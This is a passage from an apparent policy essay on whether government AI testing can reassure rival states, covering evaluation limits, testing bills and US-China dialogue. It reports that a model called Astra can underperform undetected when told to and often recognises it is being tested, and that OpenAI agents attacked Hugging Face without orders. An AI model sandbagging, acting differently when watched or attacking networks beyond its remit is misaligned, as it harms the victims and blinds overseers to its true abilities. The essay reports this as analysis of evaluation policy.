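Publishing test results may still be better than withholding them. Defenders can act on the NCSC's advice, and a rival that learns nothing official will rely on company claims and rumours. When the results are alarming, testers can reduce the harm by giving the median beside the fastest run and putting the main limitations in the first paragraph, since few foreign summaries will include details from the last one.

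### Could testing reassure a rival?

To calm a rival, a government would usually need to prove that its companies cannot yet do something, and tests are poor at proving this. UK AISI said that the Zero Energy results showed the models' minimum abilities and that their real abilities probably went further. A model might fail a test because it lacks the skill, because the testers set the budget too low, or because it deliberately underperformed. Since Astra can underperform undetected when told to, a suspicious government has little reason to accept another government's failed test as proof of weakness. It has more reason to accept a successful test, particularly if its own staff watched it.

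Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. Astra said it was being evaluated in 41% of Apollo's samples at one high level of reasoning effort, and in 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way, given this awareness and Apollo's short access. More time would help with some of this, since testers could build less obvious simulations. CAISI is also short of money, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. It dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement left after a few months.

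Several proposals would strengthen testing at home:

| Proposal | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act, introduced in November | Companies could no longer refuse a review of up to 60 days | The National Security Agency would do the reviews, so a rival would probably learn little |
| Evaluators inside companies | Short access and missing documents | The company still chooses the evaluators |
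| The accord's external auditor | Unchecked safety controls | Controls can work well whether or not claims about ability are true |

The bill also lets a company release its model if the government misses the deadline, so review by a body as small as CAISI could become a formality. Access inside a company doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much. OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's work will be its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish what it finds. In October three American agencies published a list of good practices for handling incidents, including the use of independent external auditors, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, but the list is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening the June order and argues that Americans should not accept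 AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Foreign governments have even less reason than Americans to accept those outputs on faith.

Joint testing could address the distrust. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. An international network of institutes also compares methods, and met in Seoul in July 2026. But the governments involved are mostly friendly, and China was not a founding member of the network, so this work mainly reassures allies about each other.

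After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The incident channel could help if an AI agent attacked a foreign network without anyone's orders, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, because the victim might otherwise mistake it for a state attack. The announcement did not commit either country to testing the other's models.

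Neither government is likely to hand the other an unreleased model with its safeguards off, since that would give away the capability the tests were meant to measure. They could start with models whose weights are already public. Each country's testers would run the same tests on the same files with the same token budget, then exchange scores and transcripts. This would leave out the secret models that worry both sides most, but each government could compare the other's reports with its own results and learn how far to trust the other's testers before relying on them for results it couldn't check.
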